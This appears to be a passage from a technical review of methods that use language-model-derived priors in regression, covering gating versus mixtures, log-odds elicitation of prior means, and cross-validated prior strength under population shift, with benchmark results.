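A mixture of the language model's prior and a standard one, weighted by how well each explains the data, was safer than a simple gate. The mixture's error was at most 7.5% above that of the best option in hindsight, compared with up to 13.9% for the gate. The gate first computed a fit with a weak prior centered on zero. It then used the language model's prior only if that prior's coefficients were no farther from the fit than the fit was from zero. On Air Quality the true coefficients are large, so even a poor prior passed this test, and the gate used it in every trial.

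In those tests, the training and test data came from the same population. *What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) removed part of the population from the training data of 15 datasets. Rather than asking a language model for numbers, the study gave it unfinished sentences such as "The impact of age on recurrence is" and measured the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The average log-odds over several phrasings became the prior mean for that coefficient, and the spread across phrasings became the prior standard deviation. The prior improved predictions on 13 datasets and on average recovered 42% of the accuracy lost by training on the narrower data. But agreement across phrasings measures consistency, and the shared errors that Zou and Liu found suggest that a consistent answer can still be wrong.

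Langseth and colleagues trained on one population, tested on another, and let cross-validation decide how strongly the prior should count. They fitted coefficients $\beta$ by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,(\beta - \mu)^\top P\,(\beta - \mu)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the misfit to the training data, $\mu$ is the average of 50 answers from a language model, and $P$ sets the relative confidence in each coefficient. The strength $\lambda$ plays the role of the prior's precision, and a value near zero switches the prior off. They chose $\lambda$ by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats this for each fifth.

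The priors helped on four of five datasets. The largest average reduction in mean squared error was 7.9%, for Boston house prices when the model was trained on areas with newer housing and tested on areas with older housing. A single run could plausibly range from slightly worse than no prior to 19% better. Control tests that attached the language model's numbers to the wrong features, or flipped their signs at random, usually removed the benefit. The content of the priors therefore mattered, although some of it came from the researchers, whose prompts included hints about the expected signs.

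Cross-validation was better at avoiding bad priors than at finding good ones. For each dataset, the researchers compared 48 combinations of language model, prompting mode and prior structure, and the worst was always less accurate than no prior. On the Boston data, the combinations ranged from 2.3% worse to 11.2% better than no prior, and the one with the best cross-validation score reduced the error by 2.7%. On most datasets, the top scores were so close that chance could have decided their order.

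On three datasets, the prior helped at least as much on new data from the training population as on data from the other population, so it was mainly compensating for small samples. The exception was cancer mortality in US counties, where adding the prior to a model trained on Southern counties improved its predictions by only 0.1% for other Southern counties but by 3.9% for the rest of the country.

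The fifth dataset, on income in the US census, had about 27,000 training examples from private-sector workers and a test set of people in other sectors. Cross-validation reduced the prior's weight to almost nothing, so the prior gave no benefit and did no appreciable harm. Langseth and colleagues point out that the prior may have contained nothing useful, or it may have contained knowledge that would have helped only with the new population, a benefit that cross-validation on the old population could not measure.
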